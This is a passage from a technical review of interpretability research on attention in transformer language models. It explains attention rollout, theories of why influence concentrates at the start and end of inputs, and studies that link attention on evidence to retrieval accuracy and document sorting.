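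Javadov tested this on 200 small retrieval questions by removing one source at a time and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. In the steps that process each token separately, the current group of layers had an average weight of 0.603, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.25. The original token vectors had a weight of only 0.228, but removing them lowered the log-probability by 6.38. The most recently completed group had a weight of about 0.09, and removing it had no detectable effect. As with heads, other sources may have compensated for the missing group, so that group may still have carried useful information.

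A second network was trained with ordinary residual connections, and its routing weights came from a fixed formula. These weights looked like softmax output but didn't depend on the text. Removing a source did serious damage only when that source had most of the weight, as the formula predicted. A network can therefore have weights to plot without having learned to use them.

### A stress test of claims about heads

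A head can pass an ablation test and still not do what its label suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, distinguished four properties:

- **Necessity:** removing the head harms the task.
- **Decodability:** a probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
- **Repair:** restoring the head's original output in the same prompt undoes the harm.
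- **Transfer:** moving the output into a different prompt carries the computation with it.

Quirke tested heads in three models of 7–8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. To check whether heads compensated for one another, Quirke removed every possible combination of the five heads selected for each task. Some tasks depended mostly on one head, while others depended on several together.

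The analysis of clock-time problems in Qwen2.5-7B at first appeared to succeed. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. A probe could read information about the task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. On their own, these results would suggest that the leading head provides the information about whether to add or subtract.

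Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.209. It rose more, by 1.338, when the output came from another subtraction prompt. The head was evidently carrying general features of the prompt rather than an instruction to add, so the first result alone would have been misleading.

No head passed all four tests. But the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, and Quirke had no successful transfer under the same conditions to show that the method could detect one. The failures therefore don't rule out transferable computations in these models.

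Masking experiments on retrieval heads mainly show that the heads are necessary. To test whether a head contributes to the dip in the middle of the position curve, researchers could take its output from a prompt with the evidence at the start and patch it into the same prompt with the evidence in the middle. If this restored the right answer more often than patching other heads from the same layer, the head's weaker output would explain part of the dip. Patching in the output from a prompt with different evidence at the start would show whether the head's output contains the answer or only information that the evidence came first.

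## Following influence through many layers

After the first layer, each position's vector mixes in information from earlier tokens, so one layer's attention weights don't show which input tokens reach the model's output. To estimate how much an input token affects the answer, researchers have to follow its influence along every path through the network.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a simple way to do this, which they called attention rollout. It treats an attention weight as the share of information that passes from one position to another. If position B takes half of its information from A, and C takes a third of its information from B, the path from A through B to C carries a sixth. Rollout adds up all such paths between an input token and a final position. For a network of n layers, this means multiplying the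 layers' matrices:

rollout = Aₙ × … × A₂ × A₁

The attention weights alone would leave out the residual connection, so Abnar and Zuidema used this matrix for each layer:

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

W holds the layer's attention weights, averaged over its heads. I is the identity matrix, in which every position gives all its weight to itself. The two halves reflect an assumption that the old vector and the attention output matter equally in every layer.

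### Three tokens and two layers

Take an input of three tokens and a causal mask. In both layers, every token attends equally to all the tokens it can see.

| Attending token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The last token's weights are flat in both layers, so its row in a heatmap would show no preference for any position. Without residual connections, position 1 still holds only token 1 after the first layer. Position 2 holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, and position 3 holds a third of each token. In the second layer, the last token takes a third from each position:

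- Token 1: 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18
- Token 2: 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/18
- Token 3: 1/3 × 1/3 = 2/18

Token 1 gets the largest share because three paths lead back to it, while only one leads back to token 3.

With the half-weight for the residual connection, the rows of the matrix become (1, 0, 0), (1/4, 3/4, 0) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The same calculation now gives:

- Token 1: 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 23/72
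- Token 2: 1/6 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/6 = 17/72
- Token 3: 2/3 × 2/3 = 32/72

The shares are about 32%, 24% and 44%, which form a U-shape. The causal mask raises the first token's share and the residual connection raises the last token's, although the attention weights are as flat as before. Influence can therefore depend on position even when the last token's attention weights do not.

The shape also depends on the number of layers and on how much of each new vector comes from attention.

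| Layers | Attention's share per layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (no residual) | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With the fixed half-weight, the U-shape is gone by the fourth layer, and by the tenth almost all the influence comes from the first token. Ten layers with an attention share of 0.1 give nearly the same result as two layers with a share of 0.5, and in both cases the shares add up to 1 across the layers.

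### Testing rollout against measured influence

To test rollout, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular. They measured influence by replacing one token at a time with a placeholder and recording how the probability of the right answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with this influence was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the raw attention weights. But the raw weights in the first layer, where mixing had not yet begun, reached 0.69. In a small version of BERT that classified film reviews, both methods correlated only weakly with gradients in the last layer, at 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights.

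*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the study for comparing rollout only with raw attention, and for taking its importance scores from the same network that rollout was supposed to explain. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because a faithful explanation has to match that network rather than an outside judgement.

The network in the verb test had no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias rollout towards early tokens, and they advised correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. That correction would be a mistake if early tokens really do have more influence in models with a causal mask, and rollout alone can't show whether they do.

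*AtMan* (2023), which presents a rival method, tested rollout on generative models. On images, rollout produced spurious peaks at the last two patches, which the paper suspects came from the causal mask. On questions about Wikipedia passages, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the rival method. *AtMan* also notes that rollout does not use the probabilities the model gives to possible answers.

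Attention sinks make rollout still less reliable in large language models, because rollout uses only attention weights and ignores value vectors. Suppose every later token places 0.7 of its attention on the first token in every layer, and the first token's value vector is close to zero. Even with the half-weight for the residual connection, ten layers of rollout would attribute 98.7% of the last token's information to the first token, which added almost nothing.

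### Attention alone collapses onto the first token

Xinyi Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same product of matrices independently of rollout. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, they studied mathematically what this product does for any input. Their model has one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward layers. They also assume that the query and key matrices, and the product of the value matrices, stay within a fixed size at every depth.

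Under these assumptions, no attention weight that the mask allows can fall below some small positive number ε. The first token can attend only to itself, so it passes nothing on to other tokens' shares. Every other token gives it at least ε in each layer. After t layers, the share of token j (for j greater than 1) is at most:

C × (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

C is a constant below 1. The bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token's share approaches 1 whatever the text contains. In the three-token example, the last token's share of itself is 1/3 after one layer and 1/9 after two.

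Restricting each token's attention to a sliding window of recent tokens slows this collapse but doesn't prevent it, because information from the first token still moves forward from window to window. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of several tokens, the influence ends up shared among the prefix tokens.

Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens work against the collapse. One such method, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. For a penalty of m per token, Xinyi Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token x places back after t layers is largest at about:

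x = t / (eᵐ − 1)

With the penalty they used in their experiments, m = 0.223, the peak moves four tokens further back with each added layer. A stronger penalty brings it closer. But the formula gives only one peak, so it doesn't explain a U-shape. They derived a similar result for RoPE, with a weaker preference for nearby tokens, in the simplified case where the model uses only its slowest rotation.

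They also measured accuracy in small networks trained to find the label of a given item among eight labelled items. In training, the right answer was equally likely to be in any position. For the test, they put the same item in two places with different labels and compared accuracy when the correct label was in one place or the other. Without residual connections or positional encodings, the advantage of the first place over the middle grew with depth, as the theory predicts, from 5.9 points with two layers to 9.1 with six.

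Residual connections disrupted this pattern. With RoPE, the first position's advantage over the middle was 37.9 points in the two-layer network, 43.6 in the six-layer network and 17.9 in the ten-layer network. In the ten-layer network, the last position also beat the middle by 15.3 points, producing a U-shape even though the training data had no positional bias. The theory can't account for these results because it omits residual connections, which Xinyi Wu and colleagues left to future work along with value matrices and feed-forward layers.

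### A U-shape before training

Chowdhury adds residual connections and considers an untrained model, in which each token attends about equally to all the tokens it can see. RoPE makes no difference on average, because random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged. Chowdhury also assumes the same attention share, α, in every layer and leaves out feed-forward layers and normalisation. The three-token example with half-weights is the smallest interesting case of this model.

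For long inputs, Chowdhury derives an exact formula. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the input, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Without residual connections, the density of influence after n layers is:

(ln 1/x)ⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

One layer gives a flat line. After two layers, half of the influence comes from the first 19% of the input, and after eight layers it comes from the first 0.05%, or about one token in 2,048. Residual connections add a spike at the last token, whose vector can pass through the whole network without mixing. With two layers and α = 0.5, a quarter of all influence sits on the last token alone, and the density elsewhere is:

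0.5 + 0.25 × ln(1/x)

Chowdhury compared the general formula with gradients in the untrained Qwen2 network and found a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE from the network barely changed the profile.

This U-shape rises only at the very last token. In the two-layer case, the density falls from 1.65 near the start (x = 0.01) to 0.67 in the middle and 0.51 at x = 0.95. In a test where the question follows 20 documents, the last token belongs to the question or the prompt's closing words, which come just after the twentieth document. The formula therefore gives the twentieth document less influence than the tenth, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo's position curve was almost ten points higher at the twentieth than at the tenth.

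In a deep network, the spike also requires a small α, because its size is (1 − α)ⁿ, where n is the number of layers. With α = 0.5 and 24 layers, the last token would have 0.00000006 of the influence, far below the average share of 0.0005 in an input of 2,048 tokens.

Training seems to widen the region of high influence at the end of the input. In a fully trained Qwen2 network, Chowdhury found that this region had spread back over the last 10–15% of the input. The valley in the middle remained and deepened, with the ratio of highest to lowest influence rising from about 100 before training to about 1,000 afterwards. Training also added sharp peaks where one document ended and another began.

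Chowdhury concludes that standard training doesn't overcome the architecture's initial bias, and that adjusting RoPE doesn't address the cause. The first claim is consistent with the gradients, but the second is too strong, because the argument that RoPE is irrelevant holds only while queries and keys are random. In Xinyi Wu and colleagues' trained two-layer networks with residual connections, the first position was 39.4 points ahead of the last with RoPE but 16.4 points behind it with an ALiBi-style penalty, so the positional encoding could reverse the bias.

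### Estimating the residual share

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replaced the fixed half-weight with a share that they estimated separately for each layer. Their matrix for layer t is:

Rₜ = (1 − λₜ) I + λₜ Aₜ

Here λ is attention's share of the new vector. They calculated it from three lengths, each taken over all tokens together:

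λ = (new vector + attention output − old vector) / (2 × new vector)

If the old vector has length 10 and the attention output adds 2 in the same direction, the new vector has length 12 and λ is 4/24, or 1/6. If the attention output points the opposite way, the new vector has length 8 and λ is 0. The estimate therefore depends on whether the two parts reinforce or cancel each other.

With a causal mask, each additional layer moves influence towards the start. A smaller λ moves it towards the end, as does a positional encoding that favours nearby tokens. The proofs of these three results assume that later tokens' attention is, on the whole, shifted towards later positions. This held almost exactly for the averaged matrices the researchers used.

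They also determined when the collapse occurs in their model, under assumptions close to those of Xinyi Wu and colleagues. Over infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the values of λ have a finite sum, but all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum is infinite. A fixed half-weight therefore leads to collapse eventually, as the growing first column of the earlier table suggests. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show which case describes them.

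The comparison with real models is the strongest evidence for any of these theories. The researchers tested ten open models, with between 3 and 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text, for a total of 30 settings. They measured each input token's influence by how strongly the probability of the predicted next token responded to changes in the input token's vector, and compared this profile with three versions of rollout. They measured disagreement as the average distance the predicted influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the input's length.

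| Attention's share | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| 1 in every layer (no residual) | 0.62 |
| 0.5 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Estimated for each layer | 0.09 |

The estimated shares performed best in all 30 settings. Measuring influence by blanking out one token at a time gave a similar result, with a mean distance of 0.10. The two ways of measuring influence differed by 0.06, so the estimates had little room to improve.

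For models with ALiBi, the researchers removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the mask and the distance penalties. The good match therefore shows that the average profile hardly depends on what the text says. Rahimi and colleagues similarly found that scrambling the words barely changed the layer profiles. For models with RoPE, removing the content would also have removed the positional information, so the researchers used averaged contributions instead. These include the value vectors and output matrices, so this version isolates the effect of the architecture less cleanly.

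The main test used inputs of only 256 tokens. With 2,048 tokens, the estimated shares still came closest in every model, but sometimes by a small margin. The distance was 0.14 for BLOOM-7B1, compared with 0.15 for the half-weight, and 0.07 for the deeper MPT-30B, compared with 0.45. A small distance doesn't guarantee that the two profiles dip in the same place.

An intervention supports the account of how influence moves. The researchers predicted how multiplying every attention output by 0.8 or 1.2 would change influence at each end of the input, then tested the predictions in six models. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM-7B1, multiplying by 1.2 increased the share of influence on the first 26 tokens by 0.78 percentage points, against a predicted 1.41. Changes were generally smaller than predicted,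 probably because later layers also respond to the altered vectors.

Chowdhury objected that an earlier version of this work couldn't separate the effects of architecture from those of training, because the residual shares come from trained networks. The objection is fair, and it limits how far the result can be called architectural. But the comparison isn't circular, because the researchers calculated the shares without using the influence they were trying to predict.

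### When the U-shape fails to appear

The same forces don't always produce a U-shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token example that has a causal mask and residual connections and satisfies their assumption about later tokens. The last token gives 0.98 of its attention to the middle token, and the middle token gives 0.99 to itself. After moderate mixing, the first, middle and last tokens have about 2%, 84% and 14% of the influence.

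*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, July 2026) centres its theory on this conditional character. Its model is closer to a full transformer than the other three, with content-dependent attention, feed-forward layers and normalisation. To make the mathematics manageable, Huan and Yuan treat depth and position as continuous and assume that the layers change smoothly. They define influence as the squared length of the gradient of the loss at each input position, averaged over the data. The "adjoint" of the title is this gradient as it travels backwards through the layers.

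At each input position, the gradient is a sum of three parts. One comes straight back along the residual connection, one comes through attention from later positions, and one comes from processing at the position itself. Early positions can receive gradient from more later positions, which may give them an advantage. The residual part gives the end an advantage only if the loss depends mostly on the end, as it does when a model answers a question after reading the whole prompt. In ordinary training, every token's prediction counts equally, so the residual part gives no position an advantage.

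Their main result on the U-shape is a sufficient condition. The attention part at the start and the residual part at the end must each exceed everything in the middle by enough to outweigh any cancellation between the parts. Simple counterexamples show why cancellation matters:

| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual part | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Attention part | −1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| **Sum** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

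Each part is U-shaped when squared (1, 1/4, 1), but adding the parts before squaring leaves influence only in the middle. In another counterexample, the model has a causal mask but its value matrix is zero, so attention moves no information and the start of the input has no advantage.

Huan and Yuan also derive how training changes the profile. A position's share of influence grows when its influence grows faster, or shrinks more slowly, than average. The equation is exact, but using it requires knowing the gradients throughout training, so it doesn't predict which shape a given model will have.

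Huan and Yuan's only numerical test is a simulated linear network with 48 positions and attention fixed at equal weights. Its influence density was 3.23 at the start, 0.14 in the middle and 1.35 at the end. Training a separate gain for each position flattened this to about 1 everywhere, but they acknowledge that such direct control is easy in a toy model. The theory includes more of a real transformer than rival theories do, but much less evidence from real models supports it.

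### From influence to accuracy

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately, so leaving it out doesn't remove any route between tokens. The layer can still strengthen or suppress what attention delivers, and Chowdhury acknowledges that its output depends on the mixture it receives. Herasimchyk and colleagues' close match suggests that these effects largely average out over many texts, though they may not for a single passage that answers one question.

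Averaging over texts is a more serious limitation for explaining position curves. In the long-input tests, a model has to find the passage that matches a question, and its heads may give that passage far more weight than an average passage in the same place. An average profile describes how much influence a position has before such matching. These theories also don't rule out training as a cause. Xinyi Wu and colleagues trained networks with RoPE on data where the right answer was always first or last, and the networks favoured both ends even without a causal mask.

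Accuracy clearly doesn't fall in proportion to influence. In the trained Qwen2 network, influence differed a thousandfold between positions. In the English 20-document test of 2026, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a somewhat larger relative, was only 6.8 points lower at its worst position than at its best. This comparison is rough because the models and inputs differ. A model needs only enough information from the evidence for the right answer to score higher than the others, so the influence can halve without changing the answer.

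MPT-30B is one of the models in which Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted influence best, with distances of 0.02 to 0.04. In the 2023 experiments, its instruction-trained version no longer showed a dip in the middle on identifier pairs when the prompt also gave the identifier before the list. This change didn't alter the mask, the depth or the residual connections, so the model could overcome whatever disadvantage the architecture gives to the middle when the identifier came first.

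The theories also don't easily explain why similar models behave differently. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B both have causal masks, residual connections and RoPE, yet they mostly favoured opposite ends of the input. Different residual shares might explain this, and researchers could check by estimating the shares for both models.

Even a perfect prediction of how much a passage influences the answer would not show whether it pushes the model toward a right or wrong one, and a misleading passage can have as much influence as the evidence. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and accuracy to future work. Testing it would require measuring both on the same prompts, with the same evidence placed at each position in turn, and checking whether the model gets the answer wrong on the questions where the evidence loses the most influence.

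## Whether attention on the evidence predicts accuracy

Researchers can read an open model's attention weights in the same run that produces its answer. If the model gets questions wrong because it attends too little to the evidence, the evidence should receive less weight in runs where it fails than in runs where it succeeds. Hsieh and colleagues had already linked the attention a document receives to whether the model uses it. Yinuo Liu's November 2026 study makes this comparison trial by trial and is the best support so far for using attention weights to predict errors.

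### Attention and loss in the same trials

Each input hides one sentence of evidence, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", at a random position and ends by asking for the river's code. Liu recorded the probability that the model gave the correct number, as well as whether it answered correctly. The loss compares this probability with the one in a short input without filler:

loss = ln(probability in the short input / probability in the long input)

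A loss of 0 means that the filler did no harm, and a loss of 0.69 means that it halved the probability.

Some inputs contained neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence. Others contained competing statements in the same format as the evidence, about subjects drawn at random from 51 nouns. Some of these statements contradicted the evidence by giving a different code for the river.

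Liu measured the attention mass on the evidence, a\*, from the prompt's last token and averaged it over the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence in the short input. For one head and one evidence token with score s\*, the softmax gives:

a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + sum of exp(s) over all other tokens)

Suppose the evidence's exponential is 1,000 and each of 1,000 filler tokens has an exponential of 0.1. The evidence then gets a weight of 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. Adding another 1,000 filler tokens would lower this only to 0.83, but adding a single token with an exponential of 900 instead would lower it to 0.50.

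The models' behavior was broadly consistent with this formula. On inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy was 96–100% with neutral filler and 11–21% with competing statements. Conflicts caused most of the loss in accuracy. On inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across the five models was 97–100% without a conflict and 25–52% with one.

The table shows how much of the variation in loss a straight-line fit explains, using either the logarithm of 1/a\* or the logarithm of the input's length. It covers inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens.

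| Model | Trials | Explained by attention | Explained by length | Slope for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 2.75 |

The result is clear across the 126,473 trials, where the 58% of variation explained corresponds to a correlation of 0.76. The slopes are steeper than 1, the value they would have if the probability of the right answer fell in proportion to attention mass. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability fell to about a fifth of its value when attention mass halved.

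Attention was also the better predictor among trials with the same length and evidence position, so the link isn't just due to long inputs having both lower attention and higher loss. For inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained 32% of the variation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% in Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained 2–3%.

### The threshold and the role of conflicts

Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost no accuracy until attention mass on the evidence fell to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short input. Below that, the loss rose steeply. A plot of attention by position could therefore have a different shape from the position curve. A fall in attention mass from 0.70 to 0.40 would barely reduce this model's accuracy, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 could make it lose much of its accuracy. Other models have different thresholds.

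Among inputs without conflicts, attention explained only 2–10% of the variation in loss. One reason is that the losses there were small, which left little variation to explain. But these inputs are the closest to an ordinary position test, in which no other passage gives a conflicting answer to the same question. The strong fit therefore comes mostly from inputs with conflicts, which such tests avoid.

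A conflict can also cause errors both by drawing attention away from the evidence and by supplying a wrong number that the heads can copy. Attention mass on the evidence falls in both cases, so it can't show which effect causes the error. After Liu accounted for attention mass, the number of conflicts explained at most four percentage points more of the variation. This is consistent with conflicts causing errors by lowering attention to the evidence, but also with the copied numbers causing them, because the two effects occur together.

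In the tests with competing statements, every input of 4,096 or more tokens contained at least one such statement. Among those inputs, the average loss in Qwen2.5-1.5B still rose as attention fell, so the result does not come only from the difference between inputs with and without conflicts.

Liu did not change the attention weights and describes the result as "predictive, not causal". A poorly encoded piece of evidence might both attract less attention and lead to a wrong answer. The study also used a single artificial task, and the models in this analysis had at most three billion parameters.

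### Competition among thousands of documents

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* found a similar pattern in a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained to name the document that answers a question. The table shows the model's results as the number of documents grew. The attention figures are for layer 19, where the model begins to settle on an answer. The last column is the length of the correct document's contribution divided by the length of the layer's whole attention output, so it accounts for the value vectors.

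| Documents | Model names the right one | At least one head ranks it first | Relative length of its contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 |

Some heads could still rank the right document first on questions where the model couldn't name it. A document ranks first if it scores higher than each of the others, but its weight depends on the sum over all of them, so thousands of slightly lower scores can leave it with almost no weight. This comparison is weaker than a trial-by-trial one, though, because anything that declines as documents are added would appear to track accuracy.

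*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept inputs at 128,000 tokens and varied the share of hard distractors, which are passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. Accuracy fell steeply as that share rose from 0 to 10%, then much more slowly. In one test, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline occurred between 0 and 10%.

The attention scores may explain this. In Llama-3.1-8B's retrieval heads, the scores of hard distractors were on average 5.83 closer to the evidence's score than those of repetitive filler. Each hard distractor token therefore adds about e^5.83, or 340, times as much to the softmax's denominator as a token of repetitive filler. When hard distractors make up a tenth of all the filler, they account for 97% of what the filler adds to the denominator, and adding more of them reduces the evidence's weight less and less.

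Another experiment by Gao and colleagues fits this explanation less well. They shortened inputs from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens by removing only random passages, leaving about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors. By their formula, the evidence's weight should hardly have changed, but accuracy rose about as much as when they removed hard distractors instead. Random Wikipedia passages probably draw more attention away from the evidence than repetitive filler does, which may account for part of the gain. The rest would have to come from an effect of length that the formula leaves out.

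Outsiders can't compare attention with accuracy in models whose internals they can't inspect. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* found that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% with 100 distractors to 80% with 300, in ten trials each. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish that interference in attention caused the drop, because the experiment recorded no attention scores.

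### When the filler is hidden

If filler lowers accuracy only by competing with the evidence for attention, hiding the filler should restore accuracy. Du and colleagues tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split each problem into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them.

They first used essays as filler and, in a separate run, asked the model to recite the evidence and question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited both without error for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. They then blocked attention to the filler while keeping every other token's position number the same. The model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, but the two were much farther apart. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change,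 in percentage points, with 30,000 blocked filler tokens.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | −50.0 | 66.0% | −34.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1% | −19.6 | 64.5% | −15.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 62.8% | −21.1 | 53.8% | −11.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 57.3% | −50.0 | 34.8% | −7.9 |

Hidden tokens can't take attention weight from the evidence, so dilution can't explain these drops. The heads may still have given the evidence less weight, because RoPE makes attention scores depend on distance. Du and colleagues didn't compare attention with accuracy, so their results don't rule this out.

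Yinuo Liu replied that hiding the filler is itself harmful. In the retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, hiding neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. Liu attributes the drop to the long gap that hidden tokens leave in the position numbers, since the model never encountered such a gap in training. Du and colleagues' own results point the same way. On programming, Llama lost 50 points with hidden filler but only 19.4 with visible blank space.

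The size of the effect depends on the model. In the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, hiding the filler lowered the probability of the right answer by only about 10–33%.

### What remains unsettled for reasoning

Liu's reply is convincing for retrieval, but the evidence on reasoning tasks is less clear. When Liu repeated the hidden-filler test on MMLU with two other models, accuracy again fell by 11–18 points at 30,000 tokens. The longest comparison with visible filler on MMLU was at 4,096 tokens, using Qwen2.5-1.5B. Accuracy was 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with hidden text and 36.0% with blank space. Blank space lowered accuracy the most, although Du and colleagues chose it as the least distracting filler. It had no such effect at 2,048 tokens.

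The objection to hidden filler also doesn't apply to the essay experiment, because the essays were ordinary visible text. They lowered accuracy even on problems that the model could recite. They may have distracted the model, or the length itself may have made reasoning harder. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to give a model the same reasoning problems with 30,000 tokens of neutral text, essays and hidden filler in turn, and record the attention mass on the evidence each time.

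*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) recorded attention in Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering. The model was given simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant statements about probabilities and weights mixed in, and it attended much more to these statements when it got the answer wrong. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a model may also attend to a distractor to dismiss it. The problems Qwen3-4B-Thinking got wrong may also have been harder in other ways.

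### Sorting documents by attention

If the evidence gets high attention even when the model answers wrongly, the attention weights should help improve the input. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, tried this with invented biographies, so that the model could not answer from memory. Each question was about one biography, and the others were distractors. An input of 30,000 tokens held about 180 biographies.

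Attention sorting adds up the attention that each document receives from the first token of the answer, across all heads and layers. Documents near the end received the most, and those at the start had a smaller advantage. But the document with the answer generally received much more than a distractor would in the same place. The method therefore sorts the documents so that those with the most attention come last, and may repeat this several times before the model answers.

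An invented example shows why repeating the sort can help. Suppose there are ten documents, each distractor's attention equals its position number, and the evidence gets 2.2 times as much attention as a distractor would in its place. If the evidence starts second, it gets 4.4, and sorting the documents from least to most attention moves it to fourth. It then gets 8.8 and moves to eighth, and a third sort puts it last.

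Sorting more than doubled the accuracy of two weaker models at 30,000 tokens. With sorting, a small Llama 2 model trained on long documents matched Claude 2 on this task. These gains confirm that even averaged attention contains information about relevance. But sorting also moves the right biography to the end, where these models do better anyway, so the gains don't show that more attention caused the better answers. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that distractors in real search results are more relevant than those in this task, so sorting might move them toward the end too.

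*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether repeated sorting is necessary only because position distorts the attention weights. An automated research system called FARS generated the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. The human authors made minor revisions and confirmed that the results came from code that had actually run.

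The system estimated the usual attention at each position from documents that received little attention, then subtracted or divided out this bias before sorting once. The table shows accuracy on 600 questions with inputs of about 28,000 tokens.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with bias correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
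| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

There was little to correct in the Llama model, since one sort had already moved the evidence almost to the end. YaRN, which favours recent text much more strongly, gained 8.7 points from the correction, but that closed only 37% of the gap to the score with five sorts. Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does more than correct for position, though a poor estimate of the bias could also explain the remaining gap. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, because FARS chose the correction's settings using the same questions it reported results on.

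### The attention basin

*Attention Basin* (Yi, Ling and colleagues, ACL 2026) makes a more direct case that attention explains the position curve. The study, which covered ten models, found that documents at the start and end of a list get more attention from the question than those in the middle, a U-shaped pattern it calls the attention basin.

The pattern depends on how documents are marked in the input. The U shape disappeared when Yi and colleagues, in their 2025 preprint, removed the punctuation, capital letters and document labels. A bias caused only by the causal mask and residual connections shouldn't depend on punctuation, so part of the pattern probably comes from a learned response to the boundaries between documents.

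To link attention to accuracy, they gave models two relevant documents and one irrelevant one in all six possible orders. The models answered more accurately in the orders that gave the relevant documents the most attention. They then developed a method that uses a model's shallowest layer to measure its usual attention at each position, and puts the most relevant documents where attention is highest. The table compares this method with simpler ways of ordering five retrieved documents. Accuracy is averaged over ten models and attention over nine.

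| Order | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Attention on relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.6% | 32.8% | 0.0222 |
| Most relevant first | 42.6% | 32.9% | 0.0222 |
| Most relevant last | 43.6% | 34.5% | 0.0234 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.9% | 32.1% | 0.0222 |
| By measured attention | 44.7% | 34.7% | 0.0236 |

The two orders with the highest attention also had the highest accuracy, as the theory predicts. But the gains were small, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA the method beat putting the best document last by only 0.2 points. Putting the best documents at both ends did about as well as a random order, which is surprising if the U-shaped pattern determines accuracy. Relevant documents received about four times as much attention as irrelevant ones in every order, so their content mattered far more than their position.

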